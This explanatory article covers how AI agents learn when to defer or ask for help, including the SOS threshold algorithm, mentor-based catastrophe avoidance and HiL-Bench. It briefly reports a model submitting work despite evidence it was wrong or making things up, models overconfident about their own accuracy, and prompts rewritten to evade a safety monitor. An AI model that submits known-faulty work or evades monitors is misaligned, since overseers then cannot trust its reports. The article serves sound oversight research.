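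Another kind of guarantee applies before training has reached the minimum. In *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023), the researchers bound how far a system's decisions can be from the best possible, given how far its surrogate loss is from its own minimum. For the logarithmic loss with one helper, and leaving aside a correction for the model's limits, the bound is

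excess error ≤ 2√2 × √(excess surrogate loss).

An excess surrogate loss of 0.01 guarantees only that the error rate is within 28 percentage points of the best. Reducing the excess to 0.0001 tightens that to 2.8 points. The bound shows that better training eventually leads to better decisions, but a shop would learn more about its own agent by testing it on held-out cases.

### Several helpers

A shop's agent may be able to send a request to a manager, a returns clerk or a customs specialist. If they cost the same, the ideal rule chooses the one most likely to be right, unless the agent is more likely to be right than any of them. The natural extension of Mozannar and Sontag's loss adds one deferral term for each helper. In *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) show that this can distort training even though the loss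 is consistent. A case that five helpers get right has six terms, so it has six times the weight in training of a case that no helper gets right. Adding a helper who duplicates another can therefore make the model itself worse.

One proposed fix rewards only the highest-scoring helper among those who were right, but training then lowers the scores of the other helpers who were right. If the manager starts with a slightly higher score on customs disputes, the specialist's score can keep falling no matter how often the specialist is right.

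Montreuil and colleagues keep a softmax for the possible answers and give each helper a separate yes-or-no output, so the answers' probabilities add up to 1 again and helpers do not compete for credit. This loss did better than the one with added terms in all 36 matched comparisons on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. It also preserved rare specialists in synthetic tests. Nobody has shown that this advantage carries over to agents, whose helpers and tasks are much more varied.

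Helpers can also form a chain, with a case going to a larger model and then, if necessary, to an employee. Suppose the refund agent is 94% sure, so acting alone has an expected cost of $6. Consulting a larger model costs $1. In 80% of cases the larger model will be 99% sure, and in the rest only 75% sure. If it had to decide every case, the expected cost would be $1 + 0.8 × $1 + 0.2 × $25 = $6.80, so the agent would do better to act alone. But if the larger model can pass the uncertain cases to a reliable employee for $4, the expected cost drops to $1 + 0.8 × $1 + 0.2 × $4 = $2.60. So the agent's decision depends on what the larger model will do next. Liu and colleagues' loss for such chains accounts for these later decisions, and they prove that it is consistent by working backwards from the last stage.

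### Training with fewer helper answers

Standard training needs every helper's answer to every training case. With three helpers, 10,000 cases and $4 per answer, that would cost the shop $120,000. DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025), in *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, consult at most one helper per case, which would bring the cost down to $40,000 or less. Their algorithm keeps a list of candidate routers and goes through the cases one at a time:

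1. It picks one helper at random.
2. It compares the candidates' losses for sending this case to that helper, and consults the helper with a probability equal to the largest difference.
3. It weights the answer by one over the probability of having obtained it, the same correction that makes random checks of an agent's log representative.
4. It drops candidates whose estimated loss is clearly worse than the best one's.

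With this method, helpers spend their time on cases where their answers could change which router is chosen. In experiments, it matched the accuracy of standard training with less than 40% as many helper answers.

Labelled examples can also be scarce, and Liu and colleagues note that a router may need more of them than the models it chooses between do. They use unlabelled examples to correct a router after training, and their experiments show that this can fix routing errors when labels are few.

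### What an agent's log lacks

The standard theory assumes that each training case comes with both the correct answer and the helper's answer. An agent's log has the helper's answer only for escalated cases, and it may not have the correct answer for any case.

| Setting | Correct answer | Helper's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mozannar and Sontag | Every case | Every case |
| DeSalvo and colleagues | Every case | Cases the algorithm selects |
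| Typical agent log | Few cases, often late | Escalated cases only |

The shop needs some cases in which it can judge the employee's decision separately, through a second reviewer or a later outcome such as an upheld complaint. If it instead treated the employee's decision as the correct answer, [helper right] in Mozannar and Sontag's loss would equal 1 in every case, and the system would learn that employees never make mistakes. With no penalty for asking, the agent would then always ask. With a penalty, the rule would turn back into a fixed confidence threshold, and everything that learning to defer adds would be lost.

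Random checks can supply the missing helper answers. If someone also establishes the correct answers, the loss on the checked cases, weighted as described earlier, estimates the loss on a complete log.

Some newer methods learn directly from incomplete feedback. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), a system learns when to pass queries to people, while the way its language model answers stays fixed. It gets feedback only on the queries it passes on, and only after they have waited in a queue. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) does not assume that the same helpers are always available.

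*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) distinguishes full information, which reveals how every option would have turned out, from bandit feedback, which reveals only the result of the chosen option. An agent's log often contains even less than bandit feedback, because errors the agent makes without asking for help may never be discovered.

### When the work is not a single decision

All of these losses were designed for a system that gives one answer to each case and moves on. A refund decision fits this fairly well, but building a checkout page does not, because there is no fixed list of possible answers and many different programs would be acceptable. A two-stage router can handle this, since it only needs to know how good each result was. Someone still has to judge the results, though, and a program is much harder to judge than a refund decision.

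The theory also assumes that cases are independent, but an agent's actions affect the cases it faces next. *ReDAct* (2026), which lets a small language model hand individual actions to a larger one when it is uncertain, points out that errors in such tasks compound. Suppose a coding agent has a 98% chance of getting each of 20 steps right, and any mistake ruins the task at a cost of $100. Checking any one step would save less than $2 on average, so an agent that considered each step separately would never pay $4 to ask for help. But it would fail about a third of its tasks, and a $4 review of all 20 steps could prevent an expected loss of $33.

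Finally, in learning to defer, the model hands the whole decision to someone else. But an agent that asks only for information, such as whether a coupon combines with a loyalty discount, can still misuse a correct reply. The training label for such a question should therefore depend on the quality of the finished work, not on whether the developer answered correctly.

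## Adjusting the threshold as feedback arrives

A system trained once on past cases keeps the same rule after deployment, even if the returns policy changes or experienced employees leave. Strategic Oversight for Support-seeking (SOS), an algorithm by Kiyani and colleagues, adjusts the threshold as helpers' answers come in. It aims for a missed-escalation rate α that the shop chooses, such as 20%. SOS runs as a separate layer around the agent, so the shop doesn't have to retrain the language model.

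### One pass through the algorithm

SOS follows the learning loop described earlier, with random checks. If the score *s*, a number between 0 and 1, is at or above the threshold λ, the agent asks for help. If *s* is below λ, the agent still asks with a small probability μ, such as 10%. Whenever it asks, the system records *g* (1 if help mattered, 0 if not) and updates the threshold and the score. Neither changes when the agent acts alone.

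Let *a* be 1 if the agent asked and 0 if it did not, and let *p* be the probability with which it asked, which is either 1 or μ. The threshold update is

λ ← λ − η × (*g* × *a* / *p*) × [(1 − *p*) × below − α],

where η is a step size and "below" is 1 if the score was under the threshold and 0 otherwise. In practice only two things can happen to the threshold. When the agent asks because of a high score and help matters, the threshold rises by η × α. When a random check finds that help mattered, the threshold falls by η × (1 − μ − α) / μ. The division by μ is the inverse-probability weighting described earlier.

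Unneeded escalations leave the threshold where it is, because the target concerns only cases where help matters. They do affect the score. If θ stands for the adjustable numbers in the score and γ for another step size, the score update is

θ ← θ − γ × (*a* / *p*) × gradient of (*s* − *g*)².

This moves the score towards 1 for cases like those where help mattered and towards 0 for cases like those where it didn't. The paper's pseudocode has *g* / *p* instead of *a* / *p*. With that weight, cases where help didn't matter would have no effect on training, so scores would only be pushed up. Developers should use the formula in the paper's text.

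The table follows the refund agent through five requests, with α = 0.2, μ = 0.1 and η = 0.005.

| Request | Score | Threshold before | What happens | Threshold after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.100 | Agent asks, and help matters | 0.101 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.101 | Agent asks, and help doesn't matter | 0.101 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.101 | Agent acts alone | 0.101 |
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.101 | Random check finds that help matters | 0.066 |
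| 5 | 0.07 | 0.066 | Agent asks, because the score is now above the threshold | 0.067 if help matters, otherwise 0.066 |

The random check on the fourth request lowered the threshold by 0.035, which cancels 35 increases of the size that followed the first. (The table leaves out the score updates.)

### Why the threshold settles at the target

Let *q* be the share of helpful cases, meaning those where help matters, that score below the threshold. Random checks catch a share μ of them, so the agent misses *q*(1 − μ) of all helpful cases. The average change in the threshold per helpful case is

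(1 − *q*) × ηα − *q* × μ × η(1 − μ − α)/μ = η × [α − *q*(1 − μ)].

This is zero when *q*(1 − μ) = α, which is when the missed-escalation rate equals the target. The threshold tends to fall when the rate is above the target, so the agent asks more often, and tends to rise when the rate is below it.

With a target of 20% and 10% random checks, the rises and falls in the threshold balance at *q* = 22.2%. Of every 1,000 helpful cases, 778 score above the threshold, and each raises it by 0.001. The other 222 score below it. About 22 of those are found by random checks, and each lowers the threshold by 0.035, while the agent misses the remaining 200. The rises and falls each total about 0.78.

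SOS builds on online quantile tracking, which *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani, 2023) uses to keep forecast ranges reliable. Suppose an electricity company wants its forecast range to contain the actual demand 90% of the time. It widens the range by 0.9η after each miss and narrows it by 0.1η after each success, so one miss cancels nine successes. The width of the range is therefore η times the number of misses beyond the allowed 10%. If forecast errors never exceed some size *b*, that number can't grow without limit, because a wide enough range always contains the outcome. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that after T forecasts the miss rate is within (*b* + η)/(ηT) of the target, for any sequence of such errors. With *b* = 1 and η = 0.05, that is 2.1 percentage points after 1,000 forecasts.

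The same argument works for SOS. Once the threshold is below 0, every score is above it, so the threshold can only rise. Once it exceeds 1, every score is below it, so it can only fall, provided α is less than 1 − μ. The total rise and the total fall can therefore never differ by more than 1 + 2η/μ, which is 1.1 in the example, however many cases the agent handles. But unlike the electricity company, which sees the actual demand every time, the shop learns about low-scoring cases only from random checks. Chance in which cases are checked adds a second source of error.

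The checks also add help requests. In the earlier example of four groups of refund requests, an agent with perfect scores needed 180 help requests per 1,000 cases to keep its missed-escalation rate at 20%. Under SOS, it would make about 169 because of high scores and 83 as random checks, or 252 in total. The 72 extra requests allow the shop to find the right threshold without knowing the value of help in advance.

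### How strong the guarantee is

Let N be the number of helpful cases so far. Kiyani and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the missed-escalation rate is at most α plus

(1 + 2η/μ)/(ηN) + √(8 ln(4/δ)/(μN)) + 4 ln(4/δ)/(3μN).

The first term is the error of quantile tracking, and the other two come from the random checks. The table uses the same settings as before, with 95% confidence (δ = 0.05).

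| Helpful cases | First term | Second term | Third term | Limit on the missed-escalation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.06 | None (the formula gives 107%) |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 42% |
| 100,000 | 0.002 | 0.06 | 0.001 | 26% |

If help matters in a tenth of requests, 100,000 helpful cases correspond to a million requests. A shop with 1,000 requests a day would need almost three years to reach a bound of 26% on the miss rate. The proof contains a slightly tighter bound, but after 1,000 helpful cases it still allows a miss rate of 83%, compared with about 90% for an agent that asked only through random checks.

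The actual rate should usually be much closer to the target than these limits. A rough calculation from the balance above gives a typical deviation of about 4 percentage points over 1,000 helpful cases, once the threshold has settled. The formula is more useful for showing the effect of changes the shop can make. For example, making the random checks four times as frequent halves the second term. When Kiyani and colleagues varied μ from 0.05 to 0.7 on one task, higher values brought the missed-escalation rate to its target faster and more smoothly, but the agent asked for help much more often.

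SOS always checks at the same rate. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that sets the rate according to the expected number of cases. It asks for the correct label in a random share T^(−1/3) of T cases, which is 10% of 1,000 cases and 1% of a million. For the rest, it gives a set of possible labels. It uses the random checks to estimate how well each of several candidate thresholds would have done. With 32 candidates and a million cases, the share of cases in which the set contains the correct label is, on average, at most 4.7 percentage points below the chosen level.

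In one test, Skalse and colleagues applied the method to a safety monitor that sorts prompts into one safe class and 13 kinds of risk. The underlying classifier correctly classified 79% of ordinary prompts but only 59% of prompts rewritten to evade it. The method stayed above its guaranteed level on both sets, using labels for about 5% of the prompts. The proof assumes that nobody chooses later cases in response to earlier decisions. Customers who learn which stories get refunds and then tell those stories would violate that assumption.

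### What the guarantee leaves open

The guarantee for SOS does not depend on where the cases come from. It still applies if the shop starts selling abroad, if an update changes the agent's mistakes, or if new employees are less helpful than the old ones. But the guarantee covers only the benefit that the system records. If employees approve bad refunds by habit, the system records *g* = 0, and the shop meets its target only in the recorded figures.

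The guarantee also covers only the average over a long run. Suppose the agent misses 15% of the first 900 helpful cases, then misses 65% of the next 100 because a new policy confuses it. The average is still 20%. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that a stronger guarantee is impossible without assumptions about the data, because a forecaster would need an infinitely wide range to be reliable at every moment. An agent would similarly have to ask every time.

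An average can also hide differences between customers. If the agent misses 10% of 800 helpful cases about domestic orders and 60% of 200 about foreign ones, the overall rate is again 20%. In *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction*, Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth (2025) study a method that adds a separate adjustment to the threshold for each group a case belongs to. They prove that each group's average approaches the target as its cases accumulate, provided the outcome of every case is known. Under one-sided feedback, each group would need enough random checks of its own. For a single customer with 20 helpful cases a year, the second term of the SOS bound is 4.2. With a 20% target, any value above 0.8 makes the bound meaningless, because it then exceeds 100%.

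An agent can meet the target and still ask inefficiently. If its scores are pure noise, it has to ask about 80% of all cases to keep its missed-escalation rate at 20%. Even with good scores, a threshold that swings between extremes can do equally badly. Angelopoulos, Jordan and Tibshirani (2025) show in *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning* that updates with a constant step size can average out to zero while the threshold keeps bouncing around the best value. Smaller steps reduce the swings but slow the response to real changes. *Efficient Online Conformal Selection with Limited Feedback* (2026) gives a stronger result for a related problem, in which a system picks a low-cost set of options that has to include at least one that works. A simple threshold update meets the target on any sequence of cases, and if the cases are independent draws from a fixed population, its cost also approaches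 the lowest possible.

### Experiments with simulated help

Kiyani and colleagues tested SOS on four tasks. In medical diagnosis, help meant further symptoms and test results from the dataset. In questions about tables, it meant running a database query. In planning household chores, it meant details of where objects were. In competition mathematics, a stronger model gave hints. They tested three models as agents on every task (Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemini-2.5-Flash and GPT-4o-mini), for 12 pairings of model and task.

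The researchers first let each model decide when to ask. The last column of the table shows the missed-escalation rate each model would have had if it had asked just as often, but at random.

| Model and task | Help mattered | Model asked | Missed-escalation rate | Rate if asking at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, tables | 24% | 76% | 11% | 24% |
| Qwen, mathematics | 17% | 28% | 71% | 72% |
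| Gemini, diagnosis | 34% | 47% | 53% | 53% |
| Gemini, mathematics | 4% | 65% | 14% | 35% |
| GPT-4o-mini, diagnosis | 20% | 54% | 28% | 46% |

In three of the 12 pairings, including two in the table, the model's own choices were no better than chance. The researchers then set the target for SOS to each model's own missed-escalation rate and compared how often the agent asked. They tried three kinds of score:

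- A confidence score is the model's own estimate of the chance that help would lead it to a different, correct answer. SOS adjusts only the threshold.
- A representation score is a weighted sum of the numbers in an embedding of the task, converted to a probability. SOS learns the weights as it goes.
- An anchored score starts from the model's estimate and learns a correction. If the model gives 20% and the correction is +1 on the log-odds scale, the score becomes 40%.

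Representation scores reduced requests in all 12 pairings, and anchored scores did so in 11. With confidence scores, the system sometimes needed fewer requests than with the model's own decisions and sometimes many more. For Gemini, the estimates on table questions and mathematics were almost the same whether or not help mattered, so no threshold could separate the cases where it mattered from those where it didn't. Anchoring worked best where the model's estimate was informative, and the system first had to unlearn estimates that were misleading.

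In another test on diagnosis, a score based only on the patient's information worked about as well as one that also used the agent's proposed answer. On such a task, before the agent starts on an answer, the system could decide whether to ask for help.

These comparisons favour SOS somewhat. The counts of 12 and 11 come from the best-performing versions of each score, and the researchers chose the settings, such as step sizes, that produced the fewest requests on a separate stream of cases. The targets were also lenient, from 11% to 71%, so the experiments don't show how many requests a strict target such as 5% would require.

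A lower missed-escalation rate does not always mean better work, either. When Qwen got help with every diagnosis, its accuracy went from 37.4% to 36.9%. Help corrected its answer in 10.6% of cases, so it must have made a right answer wrong in about 11.1%. SOS does not count these new errors, so on this task it would lead the agent to ask for help that did not improve its accuracy overall.

All three models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may be better at deciding when to ask. No people answered requests during the experiments. SOS could perform worse with employees who take an hour to reply, misread the question or tire of random checks, and nobody has yet reported testing it under those conditions.

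### When an error cannot be undone

A target of 20%, or even 1%, makes no sense for deleting the only copy of the shop's customer records. SOS explores by asking, but most algorithms that learn from experience explore by trying each option and seeing what happens, which assumes that they can recover from any mistake. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study what an agent can learn without that assumption.

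In this model, the agent sees a situation at each step and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's overall chance of avoiding it is the product of these probabilities. An agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps. When the agent asks, it learns what the mentor would do but not the probabilities. Its regret is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus its own.

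The agent needs some way to apply the mentor's answers to new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume that an action the mentor chose in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one, and that any extra risk is at most proportional to the distance between the two. They call this local generalization. A sequel, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of two spots on X-rays, 3 mm and 3.1 mm across, which probably carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumps at 3 mm, a good measure of distance should place the two cases far apart. Such a measure can be hard to find for a software agent. The file names "customers_old" and "customers" look alike, but deleting the second file could ruin the shop.

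Plaut and colleagues prove that local generalization alone is not enough for an agent to safely ask less and less often. If the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, any agent whose rate of asking falls towards zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the possible situations into so many small regions that the agent can ask about only a few of them. Knowing the right action in one region doesn't help the agent choose in another, so it has to guess in most of them. Each wrong guess adds a little risk, and over enough steps a catastrophe becomes nearly certain.

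If the mentor's policy comes from a known set of policies that is simple enough to learn, an agent can make both its total regret and the share of steps on which it asks for help approach zero over a long enough series of tasks. The agent gives more weight to policies that have agreed with the mentor's past answers, and uses them to propose an action. It also occasionally asks for help at random to keep learning. Before it acts, it looks for a similar situation in which the mentor chose the same action, and asks for help if there is none. Learning the policy limits the number of mistakes, and the check for unfamiliar situations limits how dangerous each one can be.

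The sequel extends the result from avoiding catastrophe to doing the job well. The agent's average performance per step approaches the mentor's, in a setting where actions can have permanent effects and nobody resets the environment. Without a mentor, an agent in this setting could face two untried actions, one leading to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, with no way to tell in advance which is which.

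However, the agent can take a very long time to become self-sufficient. The sequel's catastrophe-avoidance result bounds the share of steps on which the agent asks for help. If *n* numbers describe each situation, this bound shrinks like T^(−1/(2*n* + 2)) over T steps. Ignoring constants, it is 3% after a million steps when *n* is 1, but 53% when *n* is 10. Halving it again with *n* = 10 would take about four million times as many steps. Text embeddings often have hundreds of dimensions, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a shop's agent will need noticeably less help within any realistic period.

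The guarantee is also measured against the mentor's performance. If employees approve dangerous deletions, an agent that matches them will be just as dangerous. Plaut and colleagues argue that a high-stakes application needs a mentor who is almost always safe, and that without one it may be better not to build the application.

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), a small experiment, shows why the trigger for asking matters. An agent playing a video game under unfamiliar conditions could get moves from an expert whenever it was unsure which action to take. This improved its results even when it asked rarely, but it often began asking only after it had made a mistake. The expert can still help it recover in a game, but asking that late would not help an agent that had made an irreversible mistake, such as permanently deleting customer records.

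## Training a language model to ask at the right times

SOS adjusts a threshold outside the language model. A developer can also train the model itself to ask at better moments. Even without such training, a model behaves as if it had a threshold for asking, and that threshold differs greatly between models.

### The thresholds models start with

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured these implicit thresholds in eight models. Each model predicted a human decision, such as whether a lender approved a loan or a guest cancelled a hotel booking, then chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate. The prompt included a hint with a known accuracy, such as that lenders approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700. The researchers varied this accuracy and estimated the threshold at which each model escalated half the time. The last column gives the cost ratio that threshold implies, 1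 / (1 − threshold).

| Model | Implicit threshold | Implied cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% | None |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | None |

A threshold over 100% means that, on the fitted trend, the model would escalate more than half the time even if its predictions were always right. Model size did not predict the threshold. The larger Qwen model escalated more readily than the smaller one, but GPT-5-mini escalated far less readily than the smaller GPT-5-nano. A business that switched from GPT-5-nano to GPT-5-mini with the same prompts would in effect go from treating an error as 11 times as bad as a request for help to treating it as twice as bad.

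The researchers then removed the hint to infer each model's estimate of its own accuracy. If a model escalates 30% of cases without a hint, and also escalates 30% when the hint is 85% accurate, it behaves as if its own accuracy were 85%. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 66% of 304 combinations of model and condition. On average, GPT-5-mini's estimate was close to its actual accuracy (80% versus 78%), but it was as much as 38 percentage points too low on some loan decisions and as much as 27 points too high on some toxic comments.

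Better prompts moved the thresholds closer to the correct values. The next table shows how often two models chose correctly between acting and escalating when an error was counted as four times as bad as a request, which puts the correct threshold at 75%.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Hint and stated costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Hint and more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
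| Hint, stated costs and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Neither reasoning nor stating the costs helped Qwen much alone. With reasoning alone, its predictions were more accurate, but it asked for help less often and so acted in many cases where it should have asked. With both changes, it could work out what the stated costs implied.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples. Each example showed how to take the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio, and escalate if the result was above 1. The trained model made the right choice in almost 100% of cases, including on film recommendations, which were not in its training data.

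When the researchers removed the hint, this fell to about 84%. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it started from a made-up figure for its own accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. At a cost ratio of 50, the guess does no harm because the threshold is 98%, so the agent should ask either way. At a ratio of 4, the guess matters, and the model was right only 48% to 68% of the time. The training had taught it to apply a threshold but not to judge its own accuracy. A shop could still use a model like this if it supplied the accuracy from a separate source, such as a calibrated probe.

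### How a reward sets the threshold

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes the behaviour that earned high rewards more likely. Any such reward implies a threshold, whether or not the developer chose one. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, asking earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t* / (1 − *t*) points. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, answering earns on average

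*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* / (1 − *t*),

which is above zero only when *p* is above *t*. A penalty of 1 point gives a threshold of 50%, 3 points give 75%, and 9 points give 90%.

The refund agent's threshold of 96% requires a penalty of 24 points. Each point represents $4 in the shop's original costs, since a right decision saves $4 compared with asking and a wrong one loses $96.

If wrong answers carry no penalty, the threshold is zero, and the model does best by guessing, however unsure it is. Trinh and colleagues point out that popular coding benchmarks score agents this way. An agent that guesses a missing requirement and happens to be right scores the same as one that would have asked.

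Their own reward gives 0.3 points for a question about a real gap in the task and takes away 0.1 for an irrelevant or repeated one. If *v* is the probability that a question is relevant, asking raises the expected reward when 0.3*v* exceeds 0.1(1 − *v*), so the threshold for asking is 25%. The agent also earns up to 1 point at the end for the share of gaps its questions uncovered. In a task with four gaps, uncovering each one adds another 0.25 points, which lowers the threshold to about 15%. That threshold would be too high for a shop whose costs imply one of 4%, while a developer who hates interruptions would need a higher one.

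### HiL-Bench: finding the gaps in a task

Trinh and colleagues used this reward to train a model on HiL-Bench, the benchmark they released in April 2026. It contains 300 tasks, half in software engineering and half in writing SQL database queries. Annotators took tasks that strong models could already solve and added 1,131 blockers, an average of 3.8 per task. In 42% of these, information is missing, as when a query asks for "quick pit stops" but nothing defines "quick". Another 36% are ambiguous, such as a request for countries in the Middle East, and 22% are contradictory.

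A blocker has to stop the agent from finishing the task correctly, have one definite resolution, and be practically impossible to guess. For example, annotators could not hide a setting such as "three retries", because an experienced developer would guess it. To check this, the researchers kept only tasks that models almost never solved without asking but that at least one model usually solved once it had the missing information.

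The agent asks its questions through a tool, which uses another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to compare each question with the list of blockers. If the question targets a blocker, the tool returns the resolution, and otherwise it replies that the question is irrelevant. Most blockers emerge only as the agent works. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the blockers in SQL tasks when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description.

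The table gives the April results. A task counts as solved if at least one of the agent's three attempts succeeded. Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall described earlier.

| Model and domain | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, SQL | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4, SQL | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
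| Gemini 3.1 Pro, SQL | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, SQL | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, software | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4, software | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, software | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, software | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

The drop in solved tasks looks large next to the recall figures because the agent has to resolve every blocker in a task. If blockers were independent, an agent that resolved 61% of them would resolve all four in a task 14% of the time. With three attempts, it would succeed at least once on about 36% of tasks, close to Claude's actual 39%. Moderate improvements in recall can therefore greatly increase the number of tasks solved.

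The models failed in different ways. On SQL tasks, the GPT models mostly reasoned from false assumptions and asked fewer than two questions per task. Gemini asked between six and seven, many of them too broad. Claude sometimes submitted work despite explicit evidence that the work was wrong. The researchers judged that Claude had pursued the wrong goal or made something up in 20 of the SQL runs where it had the tool, and it submitted work despite such evidence in 8 of those. With so few runs, the rate is only a rough estimate.

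The researchers trained one version of Qwen3 32B, an open-weight model, on 120 SQL tasks and another on 120 software tasks. They tested both on 30 held-out tasks from each domain. *HiL-Bench*, a blog post on the results by Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026), reports that Ask-F1 rose by 28 percentage points on SQL and 17 on software. Both precision and recall improved, and the models solved more tasks. Each version also improved on the domain it was not trained on, though by less.

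Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general ability to detect uncertainty it cannot resolve alone. The gain in precision supports this, since a model that had only learned to ask more often would probably also have asked more irrelevant questions. But every task in HiL-Bench has several blockers, so the experiment could not show whether the trained model avoids asking when nothing is missing. The test set also has only 30 tasks per domain, so one task changes the share solved by 3.3 percentage points.

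Newer models do much better on Trinh and colleagues' benchmark. On the current leaderboard, Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 scores 79.7%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 77.3% and xAI's Grok 4.7 scores 76.0%, differences small enough to be due to chance. GPT-5.4 scores 9.7%, while the newer GPT 6 Astra scores 65.3%. But Claude Opus 4.8 scores lower than Opus 4.7, and GPT 5.6 Sol scores lower than GPT 5.5. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38.3% on the leaderboard but 24% in the original paper, with no explanation for the difference, so the leaderboard scores are best compared only with each other. They also don't show how many questions each agent asked.

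Some differences between agents come from the software around the model. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) found that some coding agents benefited far more than others from instructions to ask more.

### Stating the costs in the prompt

A fixed reward trains a model for one set of penalties. If the shop hires more employees and questions become less of a burden, the shop would have to train the model again. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (Berant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoids this retraining by including the penalties in each prompt.

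Their assistant answers questions that may have several meanings, such as how many national basketball championships Louisville has won, which could refer to the men's or the women's team. It can guess, answer both versions, or ask which one the user means. The reward is

accuracy − α × (number of questions) − β × (number of words in the answer),

where accuracy runs from 0 to 100. If asking is expected to raise accuracy by more than α points, the assistant should ask.

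During training, one copy of a small model, Gemma 2 9B, played the user and another played the assistant. They held many conversations about each question under nine combinations of α and β. The researchers compared strategies by their average reward over all meanings of a question. Copying the individual conversations with the highest reward would have taught the assistant to guess, since some guesses are lucky. Guessing "men's team" earns a high reward when the user means the men's team, but its average also includes the users who mean the women's team. The researchers then trained the assistant on the best conversations that used the strategy with the highest average.

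On ambiguous questions about financial documents, the trained assistant averaged a reward of 54.3. The untrained model averaged 33.0 when the researchers prompted it to reason about the point penalties, and 45.5 when they made it always ask. The trained assistant also asked less often when asking was penalized. On general-knowledge questions, it asked in 55% of conversations when there was no penalty and in 18% when each question carried a 20-point penalty. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted with the same penalties but not trained on them, asked more often when the penalty rose, from 24% to 50%.

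The trained assistant also worked with costs that were not in its training data, asking at rates between those for the nearest costs that were. The shop could therefore raise the cost of a request when its employees are busy and lower it when they are free, without retraining the assistant.

The assistant was less reliable at choosing which questions to stop asking. When the cost rose from 0 to 20, the best strategy changed for some financial questions, and the assistant made the right change in 62% of those cases. Of all the changes it made, 58% were right. A user who sees only the overall rate of asking could easily overestimate how well the assistant adjusts to the cost.

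The value of a clarifying question also depends on how well the model can use the answer. Always asking raised the untrained model's accuracy by 10 points on ambiguous questions about financial documents, where it had the relevant table, but by only 2 points on general-knowledge questions. For example, clarifying that the user means the women's team doesn't help much if the model lacks information about how many championships that team has won.

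### Training to a question budget

Some developers may find it easier to say how many questions they will tolerate than what each one costs. Rajput and Vogelstein (2026), in *Pareto-Dominant Clarification*, train a coding model to write the best code it can while keeping its average number of questions within a budget. The training puts a price λ on each question and adjusts it after every batch of tasks:

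λ ← λ + 0.1 × (average questions per task − budget).

If the budget is 0.75 and the model averages 0.95, the penalty for asking rises by 0.02. It keeps rising while the model is over budget and falls, though never below zero, when the model is under budget. This penalty is called a Lagrange multiplier. It plays the same role as the shadow price of an employee's time, except that training finds it automatically.

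The tasks were short programming problems with damaged descriptions. A simulated user with the full description answered the model's questions. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B twice at each of three budgets, and the table gives the result of each run.

| Budget | Questions per task | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.86 | 69.0% |
| 0.5 | About 0.45 | 68.3% and 71.9% |
| 0.75 | 0.72 and 0.78 | 74.8% and 76.1% |
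| 1.0 | 1.07 and 0.86 | 76.4% and 77.8% |

With a budget of 0.75, the model asked fewer questions than before and wrote better code. With a budget of 0.5, it asked about half as many and did roughly as well as the untrained model. Budgets above 1.0 brought no further improvement.

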